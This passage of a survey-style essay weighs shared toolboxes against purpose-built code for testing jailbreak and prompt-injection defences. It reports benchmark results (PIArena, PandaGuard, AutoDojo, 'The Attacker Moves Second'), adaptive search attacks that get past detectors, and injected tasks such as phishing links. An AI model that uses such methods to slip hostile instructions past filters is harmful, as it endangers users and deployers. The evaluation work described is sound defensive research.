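A common harness also makes it easier to give every attack the same control. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks on six models, using 100 harmful requests. It divided the attacks into categories, set one query limit for each category, and gave the plain requests, with no attack, the same number of attempts. In the category with a limit of 80 queries, four attacks succeeded on between 70% and 91% of the requests against Vicuna, but repeating the plain request up to 80 times succeeded on 98%. Without that control, the four attacks would have seemed to work well on Vicuna. On GPT-4o, the best of the four succeeded on 87% of the requests and the repeated plain requests on 11%, so the attack made a real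 difference there.

Results from two toolboxes may still not be comparable. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework with modules for attacks, defences and judges, and a benchmark built on it that covers 49 models. GPT-4o's overall attack success rate without added defences was below 3% in the PandaGuard tests, but averaged 74.5% in the Jailbreak Foundry grid.

Several choices could explain this gap. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score of 10. They also tested a different and, on the whole, older set of attacks. For every attack that needed a helper model to write prompts, they used the same small one, Llama 3.1 8B, so that differences between helper models wouldn't affect the comparison. Fang and colleagues instead kept each attack's own settings, and Luo and Han equalised the number of queries.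 Each choice is a defensible way to make a comparison fair, but they produce different numbers. A shared toolbox makes results comparable only among people who use it with the same settings, so results across the field won't be comparable unless most researchers agree on one toolbox, or at least on one set of rules.

### Finding weak defences

The most important argument for the team is that a toolbox would show whether its filter is weak before anyone relies on it. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing defences against prompt injection in this way. It notes that researchers had reported many defences as effective, but later tests with other data and attacks showed them to be much weaker.

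PIArena has four modules, for benchmarks, attacks, defences and evaluation. The evaluation module acts as the judge and also measures utility. Every test case has the same six fields, and the tea example fits them easily:

| Field | Content for the summariser |
|---|---|
| Target instruction | summarise this document |
| Context | the document |
| Injected task | end the summary with an advertisement for the tea |
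| Answer to the target task | a good summary |
| Answer to the injected task | the advertisement |
| Category | content promotion |

An attack module takes a test case and returns the text to hide in the document. The platform can insert that text at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. A defence module returns the model's final response, whatever the defence does internally, so very different defences can share one interface and the evaluator only needs to look at the response. A detector, such as the team's filter, checks whether the document contains an injected instruction and, if it finds one, returns a fixed rejection message. Other defences remove the suspicious text before the model reads the document, or replace the model with one trained to ignore such instructions. The drawback is that a user whose document triggers a detector gets no summary, so PIArena doesn't report a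 detector's utility under attack.

Geng and colleagues tested eight defences on 1,700 cases from 13 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, information retrieval and code completion. GPT-5 wrote the injected tasks, which were split equally among requests for phishing links, advertisements, false messages that the user had lost access and false reports of system failures.

The main comparison uses three attacks. The direct attack places the injected task in the document, and the combined attack adds several known tricks from earlier work. Both are static. In the third attack, a language model rewrites the injected text, sends it through the defended target and revises it according to whether the defence blocked it or the target model did not follow it. Geng and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but it follows a fixed procedure, as other automated searches do, so it can be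 a module like any other. The attack took about eight seconds per test case.

The table gives the averages over the 13 datasets. The model under test was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Defence | How it works | Utility without attack | ASR, combined | ASR, direct | ASR, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | removes text | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
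| SecAlign++ | trained model | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | removes text | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | removes text | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | detector | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | detector | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | detector | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |

These numbers come from the main results table in *PIArena*. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives DataFilter's utility scores under the combined and direct attacks, 52% and 51%, as its attack success rates. It contains a similar error for PromptArmor.

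Someone who tried only the combined attack would probably choose PISanitizer, which reduced the attack success rate from 72% to 4% with no loss of utility. But the attack with feedback succeeded against PISanitizer 86% of the time. It succeeded only 21% of the time against SecAlign++, but that defense lowered utility from 74% to 58% when there was no attack. AttentionTracker stopped almost all attacks, largely by rejecting harmless documents as well.

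The utility figures combine several kinds of score. For some datasets, a language model judged whether the response completed the task, while for others a formula measured how closely the response matched a reference answer. The undefended model scored 24% by such a formula on summaries of government reports, so its average of 74% doesn't mean that it completed 74% of its tasks. How much a defence reduced utility also depended on the task. SecAlign++ cut the score for code completion from 61% to 22%, but summaries of news articles scored about the same with and without it. The team would learn more from the summarisation datasets than from the average.

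Testing on several datasets exposed weaknesses that testing on one could have missed. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, PromptGuard reduced the combined attack's ASR from 97% to zero. On the government reports, the ASR fell only from 89% to 83%. PromptGuard also had an ASR of zero on two older injection benchmarks that Geng and colleagues connected to the platform. A researcher who ran only the combined attack on SQuAD v2, or only the older benchmarks, would have seen no successful attacks against PromptGuard. The other two attacks got past it on SQuAD v2, with ASRs of 24% for the direct attack and 100% for the one with feedback. Geng and colleagues also ran the defences on several benchmarks for agents.

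Replacing the target was just as simple. On SQuAD v2 without an added defence, the direct attack succeeded 86% of the time against the small default model, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The platform's interface also supported a harder problem, in which the hidden text gives a false answer to the user's question and need not contain any instruction for a detector to find. On one set of questions, this attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard, and 58% of the time with SecAlign++.

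An attack that uses gradients gave yet another ranking. Geng and colleagues ran GCG on 100 cases that asked for summaries of news articles:

| Defence | ASR, GCG | ASR, attack with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 100% |
| SecAlign++ | 86% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 4% | 68% |

Of these three defences, SecAlign++ had the lowest ASR against the attack with feedback and by far the highest against GCG. Geng and colleagues conclude that their attack outperforms white-box attacks such as GCG. That holds for most of the defences they tested, but GCG succeeded almost twice as often as their attack against SecAlign++. The comparison covers only one dataset, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

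Feedback alone does not make an attack strong. PAIR and the related method TAP also revise their prompts after seeing the target's responses. Geng and colleagues adapted both from jailbreaking to prompt injection and tested them on SQuAD v2. Each reached only 5% against PISanitizer, while the platform's own attack reached 85%. If PIArena had included only PAIR and TAP, PISanitizer would have appeared to resist attacks that use feedback.

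The judge model makes some of these figures uncertain. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was the default target, and it also wrote the attack's revisions and judged whether they succeeded. The attack stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so it can stop on a false positive. Geng and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found 98% of them correct. If the judge wrongly reported a success in 2% of failed attempts, ten failed attempts would have about an 18% chance of producing a false success. Such errors can't explain a rise from 4% to 86% against PISanitizer, but they might matter for SecAlign++'s 21%. The judge's false positive rate was probably below 2% per attempt, since the ASR against SecAlign++ was only 2% on one dataset and 4% on another.

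Some utility scores in the main table look wrong. Under the attack with feedback, utility is exactly zero on all six datasets with long inputs, for the undefended model and for every defence with a utility score. It is zero even where the attack succeeded only 2% of the time and the target should have been able to do its ordinary work. The zeros are more likely to be missing measurements than real failures, so the average utility scores under that attack are probably too low.

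PIArena supports a limited version of the claim that a shared toolbox helps developers find weaknesses earlier. The weakness in PromptArmor was easy to find, because the direct attack has no disguise and still succeeded half the time. With a packaged benchmark, PromptArmor's developers could have run that test before they published. The weakness in PISanitizer was harder to find, because it appeared only after someone built a better attack. Geng and colleagues tested defences that had already been published, so their results don't show how much sooner a developer with the toolbox would have found the problems, or whether the developer would have tried the right attack.

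### Whether any defence is best everywhere

Shen and colleagues tested nine defences against 19 attacks on 49 models. The defences typically cut the overall attack success rate by a third to a half, but none was best once safety, cost and usefulness were all considered. Luo and Han report that Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with nine attacks and nine defences. These results give researchers a reason to test many combinations of attacks, defences and models, since a few careful experiments would be enough only if one defence were best in every case.

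The scale of PandaGuard's experiment shows both the value of modules and their limits. Its 19 attacks, nine defences and 49 models need 77 adapters but make 8,379 combinations, and running the models without defences adds another 931. The benchmark used more than three billion tokens, or over 300,000 per combination if Shen and colleagues ran them all. Computation and checking both grow with the number of combinations. Judges also disagreed enough to affect the results. In a sample output that Shen and colleagues print to illustrate the software, two judging models give the same response 10 and 3 out of 10, and only the 10 would count as a success under PandaGuard's rule.

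Luo and Han tried combining defences instead of looking for a single winner. This is difficult without a common interface, because each defence has to accept what the previous one passes on. Fifteen defences make 105 possible pairs and 455 sets of three, before anyone considers the order in which they run. Luo and Han reduced the number by dropping the combinations that harmed utility most at each stage. They measured protection as the average percentage reduction in ASR over five attacks:

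reduction = average of (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

By this measure, a fall from 10% to 1% counts the same as a fall from 100% to 10%.

| Defence | Reduction in ASR | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, which checks the prompt | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard, which checks the prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, which checks the response | 67.0% | −4.1% |
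| Four guard models, two before the response and two after | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Six defences, including one that rewrites the prompt | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Among the single defences, WildGuard gave the most protection but also reduced utility the most, and Prompt Guard 2 had the least effect on both. The combination of four guards protected better than WildGuard alone and reduced utility less. It delayed the response by about half a second, while the combination of six added just over two seconds. A team could choose between them according to how much delay and loss of utility its users would accept.

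Luo and Han measured these reductions on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to attack. They later found that the combinations gave similar protection on newer models, with six defences reducing the ASR by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same defences wrongly rejected about 8% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. In pilot tests on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks almost never worked even without added defences, so defences could hardly reduce the ASR further. A library of published attacks may therefore be of little use for comparing defences on the strongest models until someone adds attacks that work on them.

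Even with every part in a common format, Luo and Han considered it "prohibitively expensive" to test all 19 attacks against all the defences. They selected five based on how well each worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks that do poorly on an undefended model but are effective against a particular defence.

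## The case against: an attack has to be fitted to its defence

Critics of shared toolboxes think a serious test has to look for attacks suited to the particular defence, the kind Luo and Han may have left out. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) used a cipher to explain why.

Suppose someone encrypts messages by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *n*. The obvious attack is to move every letter back 13 places. The designer responds by moving letters 14 places instead. In a toolbox that contained only the original attack, the success rate would fall from 100% to zero, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker only has to change 13 to 14.

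A more general module that tried all 26 shifts would have broken both versions. The designer could then scramble the alphabet in any of 26! ways (about 4 × 10²⁶), but an attacker with enough text could break those ciphers too, by counting how often each letter occurs. The dispute over toolboxes is therefore partly about whether such general attacks exist for language models. If they do, a toolbox can package them; otherwise, someone has to study each new defence.

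### A lower bound on the best attack

Let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows and *L* the attacks in a library. Every attack in *L* is also in *A*, so for any target *D*

highest ASR on *D* in *L* ≤ highest ASR on *D* in *A*

The team can measure how well the library's attacks do against its defence, but its users' safety depends on how well the best attacker could do. The library's result is only a lower bound on that, so it can refute a claim that the defence is secure but can't confirm one.

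Suppose the team runs ten attacks against its filter on 100 documents. One attack succeeds on nine documents, another succeeds on five different documents, and the other eight never succeed. The team could report this in three ways:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average ASR of the ten attacks | 1.4% |
| Highest ASR of any attack | 9% |
| Documents on which at least one attack succeeded | 14% |

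If an attacker can try all ten attacks under the threat model, the best lower bound on the success rate is 14%. A claim that attackers would succeed on at most 10% of these documents is then false, even though no single attack exceeded 10%. The results can't settle whether a claim of at most 20% is true, because an attack written for this filter might succeed on 15 documents or on all 100, and the team's table would be the same in either case.

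The average is the least useful of the three numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) repeats Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported average results over several attacks instead of the worst case. By that standard, the one attack that usually beat GPT-OSS-120B in the Jailbreak Foundry grid matters more than the model's low average.

The bound also fails if the judge is wrong. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested would refute almost any claim of security under their most lenient judge but very few under their strictest. Someone has to read the apparent successes before using them as evidence against a defence.

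Confirming a claim of robustness requires a lower bound on it. For image classifiers, certified methods can prove that no permitted change will fool the model on at least a certain share of images. Croce and colleagues note that this guaranteed share is often far below the model's real robustness.

### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gave critics their first large body of evidence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that some defences only appeared to stop gradient-based attacks. These defences made the gradient useless but did not make the model harder to fool, and attacks designed to get around the useless gradient succeeded. According to Carlini, more than half of the defence papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had claimed significantly more than their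 defences delivered.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr's team examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test, and got past every one. Most of the 13 added no robustness, because the attacks reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of a baseline model. The developers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the other did not reply.

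The original tests had often failed because researchers took an attack that someone had adapted to an earlier defence and ran it on their own defence without considering what they needed to change. A shared library could make this mistake easier to make, since a module described as "adaptive" may have been adapted to a different defence.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence is strongest for a narrower claim, that a person had to decide which component of each defence to attack and what quantity the attack should optimise. Those decisions were the difficult part. No single strategy beat all 13 defences, but the successful attacks were simpler than the adaptive tests in the original papers and used only well-known techniques, which shared code could have supplied.

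They selected the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But they reported every defence they initially selected, including some that failed in similar ways.

### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr later took part in a similar exercise for LLMs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, which used feedback from the defended system, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

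Eight of the 12 tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to carry out tasks, and some of the material it reads contains text planted to divert it. Nasr and colleagues compared the benchmark's own fixed attack with an automated search that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The table gives their results for seven defences on two models.

| Defence | Kind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
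|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | prompt | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | hidden check | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

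The fixed attack could not test defences on GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeded, even when the model had no defence. Any defence added to that model, however weak, would have shown a 0% attack success rate. The search succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios.

The remaining five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so these figures are less exposed to judging errors than most.

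These results show that the original tests were too weak. They show less clearly how much an attack must be fitted to a defence, because the search was both stronger than the fixed attack and able to adapt. The search also succeeded in every scenario on undefended Gemini, so its strength alone may explain much of the rise from 28% to 99% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences, so a strong attack not fitted to those defences might have beaten them too.

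MELON, a defence that relies on a check the attacker is not supposed to know about, gives a better measure of how much fitting an attack helps. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with details of the paper and code. Knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points, but general search accounted for most of the success.

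People found weaknesses that the search missed. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the participants with the search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

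Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to defences in general. It allowed attackers a great deal of computation, and in tests of detectors it let the search use the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. It also left out CaMeL and similar defences, which fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. These defences are guaranteed to stop the attack in most of the chosen scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues point out that they suit only some tasks and reduce utility.

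### Defences tuned to the library

A second worry is that a successful library will change the defences it tests. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of its filter and keeps the one with the lowest ASR. If every version lets through 20% of attacks, and the team tests each on a separate sample of 100 documents, the lowest ASR will average about 12% or 13% by luck alone, and the team would report an improvement that did not exist.

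Training a filter on the library's attacks could make the test results even more misleading. The filter might learn to block all ten disguises, giving an ASR of zero, while an eleventh worked as well as before. RPO's developers optimised its prompt using previously generated attacks, and StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all used examples of attacks in training. None of the four defences withstood the attacks that Nasr and colleagues built. This is evidence that training on known attacks generalised poorly, though it doesn't prove that the developers had tuned their defences to a benchmark.

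Nasr and colleagues go further and say that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break, but their own results are more mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON were the only defences against which the fixed attack had a 0% success rate. That greatly overstated how well they worked, but the search also succeeded least often against those two. In PIArena, by contrast, PISanitizer did well against fixed attacks and badly against the one with feedback.

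Attack developers can also overfit. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks on image classifiers had been fitted too closely to two widely used models. The best two attacks on one of these models differed by only 0.03 percentage points, so a new attack's result on that model would be weak evidence of how it performed elsewhere.

RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers by Croce and colleagues, has some protection against defences tuned to its standard test. The maintainers run the test themselves and invite other researchers to attack the entries. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy beside the standard score, so a defence can lose its place after passing the test. A toolbox for LLMs could keep a similar record, but it would need people willing to keep attacking old defences. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on such contributions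 and, according to Croce and colleagues, did not receive enough.

### AutoAttack and the defences it excludes

RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, is the best example of a packaged attack that replaced much of the work of fitting an attack to each defence. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. Two are versions of APGD with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one is a black-box attack. The user has no settings to tune. The final score is the share of images on which all four attacks fail, which corresponds to the third row of the team's table. For almost every model on the leaderboard, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported.

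To make a standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues had to restrict what it could test. They excluded three kinds of defence:

| Excluded defence | Reason |
|---|---|
| The classifier's gradient is zero, for example because it rounds pixel values | Gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow, and researchers have to choose a workaround for each defence |
| The classifier includes a random step | Gradients are noisy, and the same image can receive different labels on different runs |
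| The classifier solves an optimisation problem for each image | Calculating gradients through the repeated steps is very difficult or expensive |

They argue that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They admit that randomness can be useful and that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. They judged it better to have reliable results for some defences than to accept all of them and risk drastically overestimating robustness.

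AutoAttack can overestimate accuracy under attack even for a defence that meets the rules. A leaderboard model by Xiao and colleagues, whose "k-winners-take-all" defence was among the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke, had a claimed accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues restarted the black-box attack from 30 random points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack's estimate was low enough to refute the original claim, but it was still two and a half times the figure from the stronger attack.

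The failure was detectable from the results, because the black-box attack lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the white-box attack did. A white-box attack has more information, so it should do at least as well. AutoAttack now warns users that a model may need an adaptive attack whenever this difference exceeds 0.2 points. At the time of the paper, only this model had triggered the warning.

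LLM researchers would struggle to copy the arrangement. RobustBench could define exactly what an attacker may do, such as changing each colour value in an image by at most 8/255, and rely on strong gradient-based attacks. Nasr and colleagues say gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, and they think testing LLM defences has more in common with computer security, where experts often write attacks for one system. Rules like RobustBench's would also exclude much of what LLM researchers want to test, including the team's filter, because its yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient, and most chat models, because they choose their words partly at random.

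### Putting the adaptation into modules

Another reply is to divide attacks into parts that researchers can recombine for each defence. TextAttack, a library that Morris, Lifland and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this for attacks on language-processing models, such as those that classify the sentiment of a review. Each attack has four components:

- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded
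- constraints, which say which changes to the text are allowed
- a transformation, which proposes changes
- a search method, which chooses among them.

TextAttack rebuilds 24 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable parts. A researcher who faces a new defence can, for example, replace the search method and keep the other three parts. But TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing the 24 attacks as supplied, because their constraints differ. One attack may succeed more often than another only because it is allowed to change more words.

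Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, applied the idea to gradient-based attacks on a much larger scale. They identified six choices in the design of an attack and tried every combination:

4 loss functions × 3 ways of weighting the gradient × 3 measures of change × 2 × 2 optional steps × 4 optimisers = 576 attacks

Only eight of these combinations were already known. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the best new combinations pushed a classifier's accuracy below 1% with 8% to 50% less change to the images than the best known attacks needed, depending on how the change was measured. Recombining old parts can therefore produce stronger attacks, although the gain was smallest on the measure where the known attacks were already good.

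No combination was best everywhere. In one test on MNIST, the ten strongest attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on a model trained to resist attack. Ten attacks chosen at random would have had a median rank of about 288th. In that case, choosing attacks by their strength on an undefended model was worse than choosing at random, and shortening a test as Luo and Han did carries the same risk.

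A library of parts still needs a way to choose the right combination for each defence. Sheatsley and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, an extension of AutoAttack that searches for this combination automatically. It can only combine the parts it has, so if breaking a defence required a new kind of loss function, somebody would have to write it first.

For prompt injection, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, packaged the process of adaptation itself. Their benchmark starts from existing attacks, and a language model revises them over six rounds. It learns how often each version succeeded but is not told which defence it faces. Researchers can add a new attack as a starting point or as a short description of a strategy, without changing the rest of the code. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, with AgentDojo's fixed attack as the comparison:

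| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With the same query budget, AutoDojo beat four earlier adaptive attacks against most of the defences. Against PIGuard, for instance, the best of the four reached 18.1%. Ma and colleagues argue that such a benchmark is more useful for routine testing than the work by Nasr and colleagues, which is hard to repeat or scale up because it often needed people to help design the attacks.

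This convenience makes the attack somewhat weaker. Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 49% to 71% against PIGuard, depending on the model, compared with AutoDojo's 28.0%, but they had a larger budget and access to the detector's scores. The models and scenarios also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of fitting an attack by hand. Still, a team that treated 28.0% as PIGuard's true failure rate would repeat the mistake that AutoDojo is meant to correct. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the small model Qwen3-4B, where fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

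A team that wants the best lower bound has to run the fixed attacks as well as an adaptive module. In a few cases, mainly against weak defences, AutoDojo scored lower than the fixed attack because its rules require the final text to differ from every starting point.

Some defences held up against AutoDojo's attacks. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a task, allowed 7.7% of them on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it reduced ordinary utility the most on four of the five models. Both restrict what the agent can do, so they don't depend on recognising an attack from its wording. For defences like these, a researcher can examine the rules to see which actions they permit, which attack success rates can't show.

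### Using a library as a first filter

Nasr and colleagues tested the seven defences in the earlier table on four models, making 28 combinations. Their results allow an estimate of how useful a weak library would have been. A developer who used only AgentDojo's fixed attack and rejected any combination with an ASR above 10% would have rejected 11 and passed 17. The search succeeded against each of those 17 in at least 47% of scenarios.

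All 11 rejections were correct and required very few resources. The 17 passes were all wrong by the same 10% standard. They included all seven combinations with GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack had failed even without a defence. A control run with no defence would have exposed that problem. It would have helped less with PIGuard on Gemini, where the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without the defence and never succeeded with it.

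A library with a good search module would have done much better, since the search exceeded 10% against all 28 combinations. This weakens the claim that packaged attacks are useless against defences their developers never saw. The same search code worked on all seven defences, and it got past MELON most of the time without knowing how MELON worked. General attacks have been strong enough to refute most claims of security for the defences tested so far, but they don't find everything, as the competition's results and the extra 19 points against MELON show.

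A library is therefore a good first test, provided that it includes adaptive searches and people check the attacks it reports as successful. Developers can fix a defence that fails, and they have a reason to spend money on harder tests for one that passes. Few research groups could run a $20,000 competition for every version of a filter, so they need a cheap way to decide which version deserves one. But passing doesn't show the most that a determined attacker could do, and publishing a pass as a security rating would mislead users.

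Modules can also save work on the harder tests. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to try to break their own defences and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. An expert who writes a new attack for the team's filter still needs a working copy of the summariser, a set of documents, a judge and a record of what happened. RobustBench lets researchers load more than 80 image classifiers with two lines of code, partly because connecting each one by hand took so much time. Even if every serious attack had to be written from scratch, its author could still use the other three contracts.

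## The case for purpose-built code: upkeep, adoption and shared errors

Many researchers write all four parts themselves, even those an existing library could supply, for practical reasons. DeepInception's method takes 18 lines, so someone who needs only that attack can probably write it faster than they could install and learn a framework. As an invented example, suppose a toolbox takes 30 hours to learn and saves four hours for each attack or target it supplies. It then saves time only on projects that use at least eight of them (30 / 4 = 7.5). A paper that compares a new attack with three old ones on two models would use five, the three old attacks and the two models, so its authors would finish sooner with their own code. If they expect to write a second paper of the same kind, the toolbox becomes worthwhile, because they have to learn it only once.

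Writing their own code also frees researchers from other people's decisions. Anyone who used ART's version of APGD got five restarts unless they changed the default, and anyone who used the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox at its release had to write extra code to test a filter. Maintainers may also remove attacks. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, ART's developers dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older machine-learning frameworks, along with the attacks that existed only for them. A researcher who needed one of those attacks would have to stay on an old version of ART, while a private copy would have kept working as long as the researcher could install the old framework.

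Career incentives favor the same choice. A new attack can become a conference paper, while repairing an old module usually earns a thank-you in the release notes and mostly benefits other people. The evidence that these incentives hold libraries back is circumstantial, but Foolbox's history fits it. *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a record kept by the open-source tracking service Ecosyste.ms, lists Jonas Rauber as the publisher of every release up to version 3.3.1, including a complete rewrite that led to a paper in a software journal. Another developer has published the three small releases since then. When a library depends on one or two people, development slows when they turn to other work.

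### How widely researchers use shared frameworks

*AdversariaLLM* claims that new work often bypasses existing frameworks, but it supports this with four examples, including GCG and PAIR, and no count of papers. All four date from 2023 or early 2024, when most frameworks for attacking language models were new or did not yet exist. The examples show that influential attacks began as separate code, but they are weak evidence that researchers later had a suitable framework and chose not to use it.

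Public statistics give a rough idea of use. The numbers in the table come from pepy.tech's download page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, from Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* and its records for other libraries, and from two independent guides, Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* and AI Era's *PyRIT*. A star is a bookmark that a user gives a project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. armory-library is the successor to Armory, a platform for testing defences. garak and PyRIT are newer tools for language models.

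| Library | Sign of use | Latest release or change on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 27,716 downloads in 30 days | release, July 2025 | pepy.tech |
| Foolbox | 13,827 downloads in a month | release, March 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| CleverHans | 6,354 stars | code change, April 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| armory-library | 18 stars | code change, July 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| garak | about 9,400 stars | release, September 2026 | Rubinlake |
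| PyRIT | about 3,800 stars | release, April 2026 | AI Era |

The Foolbox count is from June 2026, while those for CleverHans and armory-library are from the summer of 2025. The download figures are hard to interpret, because companies' automated systems may download the same package every time they test their software. Stars take almost no effort to give, and people rarely remove them. The 132 code repositories that Ecosyste.ms lists as depending on Foolbox are better evidence, because somebody had to write code that uses the library. The list may contain duplicates, however.

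None of these numbers counts research papers, so they can't settle whether *AdversariaLLM* is right about new attacks. They do show that people use shared libraries, and that they go on using a library long after work on it has slowed. Foolbox still had thousands of downloads a month more than two years after its last release.

Test cases and judges seem to spread more easily than attack code. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox includes the requests from three earlier projects, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and its companion package includes judges from two of them. A list of requests is easy to copy into a new program because it depends little on the surrounding code, whereas an attack may need a particular way of loading the model, recording its replies and counting queries.

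### Who paid for the older libraries

Work on CleverHans, the oldest of these libraries, dwindled without a formal end. The newest conversation listed in its discussion group, *cleverhans dev*, is from August 2019. The group's page links to the code under OpenAI's account, although the library now belongs to an account named cleverhans-lab. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 10 April 2024. Seventeen months later, 45 reports or requests from users were still open, and the owners had not archived the project to mark it as closed.

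Foolbox came from a university research group in Tübingen. It has had one release since 2022, version 3.3.4. PyUp, a service that checks Python packages for security problems, dates that release to 4 March 2024.

ART had more support. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation. It also benefited from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA (2021) wanted to elevate ART "to a definitive standard for users", with more datasets and evaluation methods. ART, which Nicolae and colleagues introduced in 2018, was still receiving code changes in December 2025, five months after its latest release.

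The same programme produced Armory, which used ART's attacks to test defences in repeatable scenarios. Two Six Labs, the company that built it, promised to support the original version only until the programme ended in 2024. Development continued because another part of the US Defense Department needed a similar tool for a programme called JATIC. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the developers started with a copy of the old code and changed it so radically that the new version needed a new package name. The company's *armory-library* tells users to expect no further development of the original. Armory survived the end of its first grant, but users of the old version had to switch to a different library.

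That strategy document also shows why upkeep takes so much work. Engineers at Two Six who accept outside code take professional responsibility for all of it, as if they had written it themselves. Outside contributions can therefore save them some coding, but they still have to check the code and deal with any faults later.

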